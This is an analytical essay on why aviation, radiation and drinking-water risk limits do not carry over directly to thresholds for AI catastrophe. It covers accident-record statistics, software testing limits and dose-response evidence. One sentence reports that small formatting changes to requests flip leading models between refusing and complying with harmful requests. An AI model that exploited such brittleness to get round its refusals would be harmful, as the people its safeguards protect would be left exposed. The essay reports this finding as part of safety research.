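# Why Aviation, Radiation and Drinking-Water Risk Levels Do Not Transfer Directly to AI Catastrophe

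## The three sector levels and what an AI level would have to state

Regulators of dangerous activities often express the risk they will tolerate as a numeric risk level, which is a probability or rate of harm that a regulator or international body treats as a limit or target. Civil aviation, radiation protection and drinking-water supply each have at least one. Many countries use the same figures because an international body or an influential national regulator backs them.

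Governments and AI companies have been seeking something similar for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. Companies have mostly defined these thresholds by what a model can do. The alternative is to state a probability of harm, as the older sectors do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other industries to consider how that might work. Much then depends on details that people tend to leave out when they quote the older numbers, starting with the units.

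### Aviation

The most quoted figure, one in a billion per flight hour, comes from the US rules for certifying large aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how to apply it. Engineers first list the aircraft's "failure conditions", the dangerous states that one or more faults could cause. They then grade each by its worst effect, and the allowed probability falls as the severity rises. A minor condition, which slightly adds to the crew's work, may have a probability of around 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The figure is 1 in 100,000 for a major condition and 1 in 10 million for a hazardous one, which might kill or seriously injure a few people. A catastrophic condition, which would cause two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, must stay at or below the order of 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹).

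The probability is a fleet-wide average, calculated as the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the operating lives of all aircraft of that type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Because the limit is "on the order of" a given value, a calculated value up to three times higher can still pass.

The figure applies to each failure condition separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that a goal of one accident in 10 million hours for all systems together, divided among an assumed 100 conditions that could cause a fatal accident, leaves 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. The figure also does not cover much of what brings aircraft down. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on mistakes by crews or maintenance staff, and its list of outside events that engineers must allow for, such as bird strikes and lightning, omits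 sabotage. Meeting the figure provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance, and the rules separately require that no single failure lead to a catastrophe.

For air traffic control, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, uses a different number, called the "target level of safety". For collisions between aircraft that should be flying at different heights, the target is 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours, of which faulty altitude-keeping by the aircraft themselves may account for at most half. Regional agencies estimate the actual risk every year and compare it with the target. In the Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* (2024), the estimate for 2023 was 1.51 per billion, in airspace that had about 1.18 million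 flight hours that year. At the target rate, that airspace would average one such accident in roughly 170 years, so the agency estimates the risk from a collision model and reports of aircraft at the wrong height.

### Radiation

Radiation protection sets its limit on dose, not directly on the probability of harm. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent charity with no power to make law, but virtually all international standards and national regulations in the field build on its advice, according to ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007).

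Radiation dose limits are set in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert, a unit of dose weighted for its effect on the body. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* gives 1 mSv a year for a member of the public and, for workers, 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, with no single year above 50 mSv. Both limits count only the dose on top of natural background radiation. Neither applies to patients, because a strict cap might do more harm than good by compromising their diagnosis or treatment. The Health Physics Society explains that the worker limit comes from a lifetime dose of roughly 1 sievert, which the ICRP regarded as tolerable, spread over a working life of fifty years.

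These are limits in the strict sense, and exceeding one breaks the rules in most countries. Even below them, the commission requires that the exposure do more good than harm and that operators reduce doses as far as is reasonable. The operator of a plant that gave its neighbours 0.9 mSv a year would therefore have to explain why it could not reduce the dose further.

### Drinking water

The World Health Organization (WHO) sets most of its guideline values for chemicals in drinking water without using a probability of harm, by starting from a dose that causes no detectable harm and dividing by a safety factor. For a smaller group, chiefly chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, toxicologists assume that any dose carries some risk. WHO's *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* (2022) set the values for this group at the concentration where drinking the water for 70 years adds an estimated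 cancer risk of at most 1 in 100,000. People cite this number in discussions of tolerable risk.

WHO's 1-in-100,000 cancer-risk level for drinking water is an upper bound from a mathematical model. WHO warns that it does not equal the number of cancers a chemical will cause, and considers it highly probable that the true risk is lower, perhaps close to zero. The level applies to each substance separately. It is the most flexible of the sector numbers, because a government can choose 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million by multiplying or dividing the guideline value by ten. Where treatment plants or laboratories cannot reach the 1-in-100,000 concentration, WHO sets a provisional value at a practicable level. The current edition of WHO's *Guidelines for drinking-water quality*, which has a third addendum, does not list the cancer-risk level among its main changes.

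### The numbers in a common unit

Comparing the three levels requires converting each to a yearly risk to one person, and each conversion needs an assumption that the original number does not contain. The aviation figure in the table is for a passenger who flies 20 hours a year and would die in any accident. The radiation figure is for a person who receives the full permitted dose every year, and it is based on the usual estimate that a sievert adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of cancer. The water figure is the lifetime risk spread evenly over 70 years.

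| Level | Status | Arithmetic | Rough yearly risk to one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic failure condition, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | Guideline used in certification | 20 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 in 100 million (death) |
| All such conditions on one aircraft, 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | Design objective | 20 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 in a million (death) |
| Collision through loss of vertical separation, 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | Target | 20 × 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 10 million (death) |
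| Radiation, public, 1 mSv a year | Limit | 0.001 × 0.05 | 5 in 100,000 (cancer) |
| Radiation, workers, 20 mSv a year | Limit | 0.02 × 0.05 | 1 in 1,000 (cancer) |
| One carcinogen in drinking water, 10⁻⁵ per lifetime | Adjustable guideline | 10⁻⁵ ÷ 70 | 1.4 in 10 million (cancer, upper bound) |

The highest figure for an ordinary member of the public is about 350 times the drinking-water figure, and the workers' limit is about 7,000 times it. Part of that spread reflects real choices, such as requiring less protection for people who take a job than for people who drink tap water. Much of it comes from how regulators built the numbers. The radiation limit is a ceiling that few people should come near, while the water figure is a cautious estimate for a single chemical among many. The aviation results also depend on how much a person flies, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year has forty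 times the passenger's risk under the same rule. A death in a crash is also a different harm from a cancer that appears decades later and that the patient may survive.

So the three sectors do not share a single accepted level of risk that AI regulators could copy. Someone who proposes "the aviation standard" for AI could mean 2 in 100 million a year, for one failure condition, or a hundred times that, for the whole aircraft.

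### How large an AI catastrophe is

The AI side of the comparison is even less definite. "AI catastrophe" means very large harm that AI causes or enables, and writers use it for events of very different sizes, up to human extinction. California's Senate Bill 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, sits near the lower end. It treats a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

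Fifty deaths is a much higher threshold than the FAA's two, but the loss of one full airliner would exceed it. The sector comparison is fairly natural at this end of the range, because industrial accidents, terrorist attacks and epidemics of that size have happened many times and an analyst can at least ask how AI changes their frequency. The billion-dollar criterion has no counterpart in the sector numbers, which all concern harm to people.

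If the drinking-water level of 1.4 in 10 million a year applied to everyone alive, about 8 billion people, an event that kills 50 of them could happen every year and the average person's risk would be about 6 in a billion, more than twenty times below the level. An event that kills 8 million people, one in a thousand, would meet the level only if its probability stayed below about 1 in 7,000 a year. For extinction, the probability would have to be below 1 in 7 million a year, which nobody could check against experience. I doubt that any regulator would accept a Californian catastrophe every year, which suggests that a yearly risk per person cannot be the whole of an AI level even where the probabilities are known.

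### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit expressed in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. In an example for AI from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a limit expressed in terms of what a model can do, and reaching it triggers safeguards. A company might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon needs tighter security before release. Developers' safety frameworks rely on capabilities mainly because developers can test for a capability far more easily than they can estimate a probability of disaster.

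Some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean the capability alone. When Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, they therefore had to explain that the term included adequate safeguards.

The radiation limit and a capability threshold both use a measurable quantity as a stand-in for a risk that people cannot observe directly. But radiation protection has an agreed estimate of how much cancer a given dose causes, and no comparable estimate converts a model's score on a capability test into a probability of deaths.

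An AI risk threshold would also have to specify several things that are built into the units of the sector levels. It would first have to state the size of the harm, for the reasons above, and then the unit of exposure over which the risk is measured. Flight hours suit aircraft because danger grows roughly with time in the air, but hours of chatbot use are a poor measure of the chance that one user among millions is planning an attack. The threshold would also have to state whether it applies to each model, each developer or the whole industry. If twenty models each carried a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, their combined yearly risk would be about 1 in 500, assuming the risks simply added up.

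An AI level would also have to state which causes of harm it covers. Aircraft certification can leave sabotage to other rules, but deliberate misuse by criminals and terrorists is among the main dangers that Koessler and colleagues describe. Their cybercrime example measures an increase over what would happen without the system, so an assessor would also need to know the existing risk. A regulator would then have to decide whether to treat the number as a limit that no company may exceed, a target to compare estimates with, or one piece of evidence among others.

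### The warning at the Paris summit

Experts from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed this comparison with counterparts from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office and several other organisations at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the AI unit of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) convened the meeting. The OECD's summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, has a section headed "Beware the analogy".

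Participants gave two reasons for caution. Frontier AI systems are new and keep changing, with little data on past incidents, and they are general-purpose, which makes their risks hard to estimate. Some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed its thresholds.

The first reason combines two problems. There are few incidents to study, and the systems that produced the record may differ from the ones developers are about to release. Time will supply more incidents, along with the harm they cause, but it does not help much if the systems differ. The second reason concerns how aircraft are certified. Engineers can divide a safety goal among a hundred failure conditions because they know what each system on the aircraft is for and can work through the ways it might fail. Nobody has a comparable list of failure conditions for a model that writes software,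 answers medical questions and operates a computer.

Both reasons apply more to some kinds of harm than to others. Participants warned against holding all domains to one standard when the evidence differs, and the OECD summary contrasts cybercrime, an established problem, with the newer risks from AI systems that act autonomously. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan reach a similar position by comparing AI with the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. They describe the harm from advanced AI as potentially irreversible, large and hard to predict. They find no other sector that shares all of its key features, but think regulators can learn from sectors that share some of them.

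The survey by Schuett and colleagues listed seven possible difficulties with thresholds, including that risk thresholds from other industries do not apply to AI. Respondents agreed most strongly with a different difficulty, conflicts of interest among those who set the thresholds, with an average of 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2.

The warning is based on a belief that the sector levels rest on four conditions, but no sector relies on all four. The first is that harms are frequent enough to observe. The second is that accident data exist, so that an analyst can divide accidents by flights or hours. The third is that the people at risk can be identified, as passengers, plant workers and a waterworks' customers can. The fourth is that an instrument can measure the hazard, as a dosimeter measures radiation and a laboratory measures arsenic in a well. Aviation relies mostly on its accident data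 and has nothing like a dose. Radiation protection and drinking water have good instruments, but set their levels where the extra cancers are too few to detect.

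## What an accident record can prove

Regulators started from a count of crashes when they set aviation's one-in-a-billion risk level. They knew roughly how often airliners had serious accidents and what share of those accidents came from faulty equipment, and they used this to derive a level for new aircraft. Nobody has a comparable count for AI catastrophe. How much that matters depends on how much the count contributed to the aviation level, and it contributed less than the precision of the final figure suggests.

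### From counted crashes to one in a billion

According to the history in the FAA guidance, British regulators preparing to certify the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s estimated that severe accidents occurred about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about 10 percent of them. They reasoned that systems on a new design should do no worse, so they set a ceiling of 1 per 10 million flight hours for all catastrophic system failures combined.

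The Concorde standard gave no number for an individual catastrophic failure and relied on the rule against single failures. A ceiling on total risk is hard to enforce because nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets it until engineers have estimated the risk from every system and added up the estimates. The regulators avoided this problem by splitting the ceiling among the assumed 100 failure conditions. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept the values since.

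European guidance that closely follows an older FAA circular contains the same derivation. It attributes the accident rate to "historical evidence" but states that the 100 conditions were assumed "arbitrarily". With 1,000 conditions, the same accident data would have given a limit of 1 in 10 billion. Only the accident rate and the systems' share of it are therefore based on statistics, and both are round powers of ten. Requiring new aircraft to be no worse than old ones was a policy decision.

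The FAA warns that its probability values are not accident rates it aims for or expects, and that a calculated probability of 1 in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. It keeps the values because aircraft certified under the whole scheme, including the rule against single failures, have been acceptably safe in service. That safety record is good evidence for the scheme, but we can hardly use it to determine whether the number should have been 1 in a billion or 1 in 300 million.

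### How many hours a number needs

If a particular failure occurs in an aircraft type at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of flying *n* hours without one is e^(−*rn*), which drops to 5 percent when *rn* reaches about 3. So after *n* hours without a failure, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing with that confidence that a rate is below one in a billion per hour takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. A single failure in that time raises the number of hours required by more than half.

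*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. The fleet would have about a 10 percent chance of ever experiencing a failure that occurs at a rate of one in a billion flight hours, which implies about 100 million flight hours in total. If the whole fleet retired without that failure, the rule of three would put its rate below 3 in 100 million, a bound thirty times higher than one in a billion. The complete service life of a successful airliner can therefore confirm the ceiling for all failure conditions together, but not the one-in-a-billion rate for a single condition.

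| Rate to show with 95% confidence | Exposure needed without a single event | What that would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million flight hours | 30 million hours | About 9 years of a 1,000-aircraft fleet |
| 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | About 900 years of the same fleet |
| 1 death per 100 million miles driven | 300 million miles | A few years of a large driverless fleet |
| 1 catastrophe per 10,000 years | 30,000 years | About six times recorded history |

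Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar answer by starting from an observer with no prior opinion about a system. After watching it run for some time without failing, this observer should give even odds that it will run for as long again without failing. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to give even odds on the next billion. An observer can be more confident only by having other grounds for confidence, and most of the confidence then comes from those grounds rather than from the test. Someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and expects it to last a million must have been nearly that optimistic before the test began.

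### Why testing cannot supply the record in advance

A regulator needs to know whether a system is safe enough before passengers board. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated for NASA how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy running around the clock would take an average of 1.1 million years to fail once. Running ten thousand copies would cut the wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still give only a poor estimate of the failure rate.

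Repairing each fault as it appears makes a program more reliable, but with diminishing returns, as Littlewood and Strigini show using test data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, testing had taken 6,380 units of running time, and the program could be expected to run for 289 units before failing again. After 130 failures, testing had taken 74,364 units, nearly twelve times as long, but the expected run had grown less than fourfold, to 1,054 units.

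The most frequent faults usually appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out requires another long run without failures. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the reliability trends of six experimental programs to the level aviation requires. Even if the trends held, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

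Engineers derive very small probabilities by multiplying larger ones. The sociologist John Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009) describes the method. If each of two independent parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and either can do the job alone, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. Laboratory tests can support the first figure, and engineers calculate the second from it.

The calculation fails when one cause disables both parts. In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines in a cloud of volcanic ash. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat a warning of four-engine failure as an instrument fault. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, which were supposed to back each other up.

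Redundancy helps even less when the copies run the same software, because they make the same mistakes. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 when its main and backup guidance computers, running the same code, shut down within milliseconds of each other on a number too large for them to handle. Having separate teams write the program helps less than one might expect. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, researchers ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

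Suppose three such versions run once a second and each fails once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, a system that takes the majority answer fails about once in 100 million hours. If they are not, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. A century of testing might not reveal whether the failures are independent.

Aviation authorities have responded by leaving software errors out of the calculation. The European drafters considered it infeasible to estimate how many errors remain in a finished program, so they did not apply their probability methods to software. Manufacturers must instead follow standards for writing and checking code, which are stricter where a malfunction would be more dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini did not consider following such standards sufficient proof of a very low failure rate. They suggested designing systems so that safety never depends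 on near-perfect software, and cited British nuclear guidelines that did not allow anyone to assume a failure rate for safety software below 1 in 10,000 demands. An AI model is software, so the aviation figure most often compared with AI risk excludes the part of an aircraft that is most like an AI model.

### Why airliners are safe anyway

Airliners seldom crash, and equipment is rarely the reason, even though these arguments imply that nobody should be able to build an airliner to such a standard, let alone predict its reliability. Downer's *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) attributes this success to regulators relying on the service record of earlier aircraft far more than their paperwork suggests. A new airliner differs little from the last one, so regulators satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm and expect the rest to perform as it always has.

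Aircraft manufacturers have been willing to forgo savings to keep designs stable. Electronic flight controls and composite materials were both expected to save weight and fuel, but manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades. The industry is also unusually thorough in investigating its failures, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years. After two de Havilland Comets were lost in the 1950s, investigators found that stress had been cracking the fuselage at the corners of the windows, which pressure tests had failed to reveal. Manufacturers have rounded the corners of airliner windows since then.

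Downer argues that the slow change and the investigations depend on each other. Most lessons are as specific as the one about window corners, and a radically new design would make many of them useless. Concorde is important to this argument because it differed from the standard airliner in its wings, materials, speed and altitude. It made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, with one fatal crash, and Downer calculates that this made it about ten times less reliable than conventional aircraft.

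Concorde's one crash is weak evidence that it was more dangerous than ordinary airliners. It is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 2 million flights to 1 in 9,000, and the low end of that range overlaps with the rates of ordinary airliners. Regulators first did their safety calculations for Concorde, but it flew too little for anyone to check the result. Downer argues that nuclear reactors, which are few and varied, have the same problem.

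Pilot training, weather forecasting and air traffic control also improved over the same decades, and would have reduced crashes even if designs had changed faster. Littlewood and Strigini are warier of gradual improvement than he is, because strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to a part that cannot bear it. In some large software systems, repairs eventually become as likely to do harm as good.

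### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a hard test of Downer's explanation because it was the newest version of an aircraft that had been flying since the 1960s. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor. False readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

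Boeing had rated the failure as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counteract the malfunction. As a result, neither the one-in-a-billion figure nor the ban on single failures applied. The FAA's current guidance still lets analysts assume that a pilot will respond successfully if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. Congress passed legislation after the crashes, and in response the 2024 revision puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and the time pilots need to respond to them.

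Much of this fits Downer's account, because the danger came from something new, and decades of 737 flights gave no evidence about it. But design stability protects passengers only if someone correctly judges whether a change is small, and here both the manufacturer and the regulator misjudged it. Littlewood and Strigini had identified this weakness 25 years earlier. A good record with similar products is useful only if the new product is similar to them, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

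The crashes also show that an accident record can disprove a claimed failure rate much sooner than it can confirm one. Suppose the fleet had flown 2 million hours by March 2019, which is probably an overestimate. A failure that met the one-in-a-billion limit would have had about a 1 in 500 chance of happening once in that time, and a 1 in 500,000 chance of happening twice. Two crashes were therefore more than enough to reject the figure, but 2 million hours without a crash would have been almost no evidence for it.

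Even then, someone has to act on the evidence. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more such crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the fault. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Regulators grounded it after the second crash, and American airlines could not fly it again for 20 months. The correction that Downer describes did happen, but only after a second crash that regulators had reason to expect after the first.

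### AI harms that can be counted

Some AI systems are already building up accident records like those of airliners. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo found that, through June 2026, its cars had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The comparison works because injury crashes are common, miles are a sensible unit of exposure, and human drivers provide a baseline.

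The same miles provide less evidence about deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over 1 per 100 million miles, so about three deaths would be normal over that distance. Zero deaths would be barely enough evidence that a fleet is safer than average. The miles provide almost no evidence about the risk of a faulty update sending thousands of cars the wrong way on one morning, because ordinary driving does not test for that failure. The same record can therefore make a risk estimate statistically grounded for injuries, borderline for deaths and ungrounded for a failure of the whole fleet.

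*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying a failure rate before release for AI systems that have no accident record. A regulator would first decide what rate is acceptable and which range of inputs the certificate covers. The developer would then sample inputs from that range, make many slightly altered copies of each, and record the system's confidence in a wrong answer on each copy. If the scores for an input follow a bell curve, the curve's tail gives the probability of an error on that input. Averaging these probabilities across the sampled inputs and adding a margin for sampling error gives an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes if that bound is below the regulator's limit. The method needs no access to the system's internal workings, but a developer would have to repeat it after any significant update.

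Separating the choice of an acceptable rate from its measurement is an advantage, since developers can otherwise settle both in private. But measuring a very low rate can take an impractical number of samples. Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians, and they borrow aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour. The formula they use for sampling error would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ images to certify even one error per billion images with 99 percent confidence. At a million images a second, that would take more than 70,000 years. They acknowledge that the formula is conservative, and if the system made no errors in testing, a simple count would need only about 5 billion images. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would be practical to test, since it would need about 2 million images even under their formula.

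The bell curve is a second weak point, because the method fits it to ordinary errors and then reads off its far tail, the kind of extrapolation Butler and Finelli warned against. In one check on text with typing errors, the method estimated that a model's answers would hold up 94.44 percent of the time, and the exact figure was 94.61. An error of 0.17 percentage points is acceptable for a system that fails in 5 or 6 percent of cases, but it is far larger than a limit of one in a billion. The scores in such tests often did not follow a bell curve, and the formal guarantee does not apply when they don't.

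Levy and Perl take aviation's software standard as their model and note that no recorded airliner crash was caused by a failure of software certified under it. The MCAS crashes arguably don't contradict this, because the software did what its designers had specified. Such a certificate likewise shows that a system meets a specification within a chosen range of inputs. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks or unfamiliar situations, and someone still has to choose the right specification.

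AI is easier to test than an aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. Ten million copies would cut Butler and Finelli's million-year wait to about six weeks. They similarly noted that a system that normally receives one input a month could complete the required number of trials in 16 days if each took a tenth of a second.

AI developers are therefore limited less by the number of trials than by whether the trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini hold that any prediction from testing requires this resemblance, and language models are sensitive to small differences. Levy and Perl cite research in which slight changes to a request's formatting made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. For common harms, such as wrong medical advice or leaks of personal data, a developer can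 deal with much of this problem by sampling real conversations and counting the failures.

### What is missing for catastrophe

That approach does not work when the harm depends on events outside the conversation. For example, a biological weapons attack that kills more than 50 people would meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk. Testers can count how often a model gives dangerous instructions, but not how often those instructions lead to deaths, because that also depends on someone having the intent, materials and skill to carry them out, and on nobody stopping them. A billion harmless conversations therefore cannot be counted as a billion trials of the full sequence from instructions to deaths. Past terrorist attacks give some idea of the later steps, though few of the attackers had an AI model to help them.

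The only natural trial for a catastrophe that kills millions is a period in which the world is exposed to the technology. ChatGPT brought language models to a mass public in November 2022. At 95 percent confidence, four years without an AI catastrophe of that size rule out only a yearly probability above about 50 percent. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, so we cannot use the record to tell which of the views people hold is right.

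Aviation also learned from failures it could recover from. Each crash killed at most a few hundred people, and the industry could investigate it and change the next aircraft. An AI accident that killed 50 people could lead to the same kind of correction. Regulators might learn a great deal from one that killed millions, but they could not plan to learn that way, and if everyone died, nobody would be left to learn. Near misses may give earlier warning if someone reports them and they share causes with the larger accident.

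Whatever people learn from one system must then still apply to the next. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and the new ones can do things that the old ones could not. Successive models are similar enough for some lessons to carry over. If one model invents legal citations, its developer has good reason to test the next for the same fault. But if a model could not design a dangerous virus and its successor can, the first model's clean record is no evidence that the second is safe. That is a much bigger change than the one between the 737 MAX and its predecessors, and capability thresholds exist to catch new abilities of this kind.

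Developers partly choose how fast their models change. A developer could keep a model's design fixed for years, add abilities one at a time, and wait for each to build a record in limited use, much as aircraft manufacturers waited for the military to try electronic controls. Evidence from use would then be far more valuable for harms small enough to be counted, but the developer would have to forgo improvements that competitors were already selling.

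## Measured exposure and inferred harm

Radiation and drinking-water regulators measure exposure and infer the harm from it. Instruments measure the dose of radiation or the concentration of a chemical in the water, and a coefficient converts that exposure into a probability of harm. In the simplest dose-response model, the added risk is the exposure multiplied by the coefficient, which for radiation is about 5 percent per sievert. Radiation regulators could not have set a limit by counting cases, as aviation regulators did with accidents, because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other cancer, and at the doses regulators tolerate, the extra cases are far too few to notice.

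Anyone with the right equipment can check the exposure. A nuclear worker wears a badge with a crystal that stores energy when radiation hits it. A laboratory heats the crystal and measures the light it gives off, using equipment calibrated against a source of known strength. For the plant's neighbours, who wear no badges, the operator calculates the dose from measurements of what the plant releases. Waterworks send samples to a laboratory, but sampling can miss contamination that comes and goes between samples. Engineers know roughly how large the errors in these methods are. The coefficient that converts exposure into expected harm is harder to get, because it has to come from people or animals with far higher exposures.

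### Counting cancers in Hiroshima and Nagasaki

For radiation, the main source is the Life Span Study, which has followed about 120,000 people since 1950. Around 94,000 were in or near Hiroshima or Nagasaki when the bombs fell, and the rest were away. The study is run by the Radiation Effects Research Foundation, which the Japanese and American governments fund. Interviewers asked survivors where they had been and what had stood between them and the explosion, and physicists calculated each person's dose from the answers. The foundation assumes a typical error of about 35 percent in these estimates and corrects for it.

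The foundation's 2012 mortality report covers 86,611 survivors with individual dose estimates. By the end of 2003, 10,929 of them had died of solid cancers, which are all cancers except those of the blood and lymph. The report attributes 527 of those deaths to radiation. Doses are in milligrays (mGy), a unit of absorbed energy that is about the same as the millisievert here.

| Dose (mGy) | Survivors | Deaths from solid cancer | Deaths attributed to radiation | Share |
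|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 38,509 | 4,621 | 2 | 0% |
| 5 to 100 | 29,960 | 3,653 | 49 | 1% |
| 100 to 200 | 5,974 | 789 | 46 | 6% |
| 200 to 500 | 6,356 | 870 | 109 | 13% |
| 500 to 1,000 | 3,424 | 519 | 128 | 25% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 1,763 | 353 | 123 | 35% |
| Above 2,000 | 625 | 124 | 70 | 56% |

At the highest doses the effect is obvious, because radiation accounts for more than half of the cancer deaths. Between 5 and 100 mGy, the foundation's model attributes 49 of the 3,653 deaths to radiation, but chance alone would move the total by about 60 in either direction. The estimate of 49 is therefore mostly inferred from the higher doses. The lowest range in which the foundation found a statistically significant increase is 0 to 200 mGy, and the top of that range is 200 times the yearly public limit.

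A larger study would not easily detect the harm from low doses. Suppose 20 percent of a population normally die of cancer, and researchers compare two equal groups from it, one of which has received a single extra dose. If the coefficient is 5 percent per sievert, they need about 1,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect of 1 sievert. They need about 100,000 for 100 mSv and about a billion for 1 mSv, because dividing the dose by ten multiplies the required group size by a hundred. The groups would also have to match almost perfectly in everything else that affects cancer risk. If smoking adds 15 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer, one additional smoker per 3,000 people would raise a group's cancer deaths by as much as 1 mSv would.

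### How the survivors yield 5 percent per sievert

According to the 2012 report, a dose of 1 gray at age 30 raised the rate of death from solid cancer at age 70 by 42 percent. Where 20 to 25 percent of people die of cancer anyway, that adds 8 to 10 percentage points to the risk of dying of cancer. The ICRP then halves the risk per unit of dose for low doses, because the survivors received their dose within seconds and laboratory experiments had suggested that the same dose does less damage when it arrives slowly. The result is an added risk of 4 to 5 percent per sievert.

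The commission's full calculation treats each organ separately, averages over ages and sexes, and gives more weight to cancers that kill early. The result is 5.5 percent per sievert for the whole population and 4.1 percent for adult workers. The commission considers a rounded 5 percent good enough for setting standards.

Some of these steps require judgment. The US National Academies, working from much the same evidence in 2006, divided the slope by 1.5 instead of 2. Both bodies also had to adapt the result from Japanese people in 1945 to populations with different baseline cancer rates, since stomach cancer was much more common in Japan and breast cancer much less. These choices change the coefficient by tens of percent, or perhaps a factor of two. Because the estimate rests on 527 excess deaths, nobody can reasonably propose a coefficient a hundred times higher.

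### The dispute over the straight line

This calculation assumes the linear no-threshold model, which holds that risk rises in proportion to dose starting from zero, so a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk. Its defenders argue that a single particle track through a cell can break both strands of its DNA, and that lowering the dose reduces the number of cells hit but not the damage from each hit. Its critics reply that cells repair most such breaks and that the body removes many damaged cells, so a small dose might do no lasting harm. In 2005 the French academies of science and medicine rejected the model for low doses, while the US National Academies endorsed it a year later.

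Studies of the atomic-bomb survivors have not settled whether cancer risk is proportional to dose at low doses. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation's analysis of deaths gave zero as the best estimate of a threshold. Its 2017 analysis of new cancers found that risk rose in a straight line with dose for women but curved upwards for men, whose risk at 0.1 gray was only about half what a straight line would predict. Studies of people who live with high natural radiation also raise doubts about the straight-line model. In Kerala, on India's south-west coast, researchers have followed tens of thousands of residents of an area with radioactive sand without finding an excess of cancer.

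Nuclear workers are a better test in some respects, because they wore badges that recorded their doses and were exposed over years. The largest recent study, INWORKS, followed 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States, of whom 28,089 had died of solid cancers. Its 2023 results showed the death rate from these cancers rising by 52 percent per gray, with an uncertainty range of 27 to 77 percent. That is close to the survivors' figure, so it gives little support to the ICRP's halving. Among workers with career doses below 100 mGy, the estimated increase per gray was roughly twice as large. The study lacked complete smoking records, a serious gap in cancer research, but excluding lung cancer changed the result only modestly.

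The INWORKS evidence still does not extend down to the tolerated level. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) puts the low doses in such studies below 100 millirem, or 1 mSv. The INWORKS analysis covered doses up to 100 mGy, about a hundred times higher.

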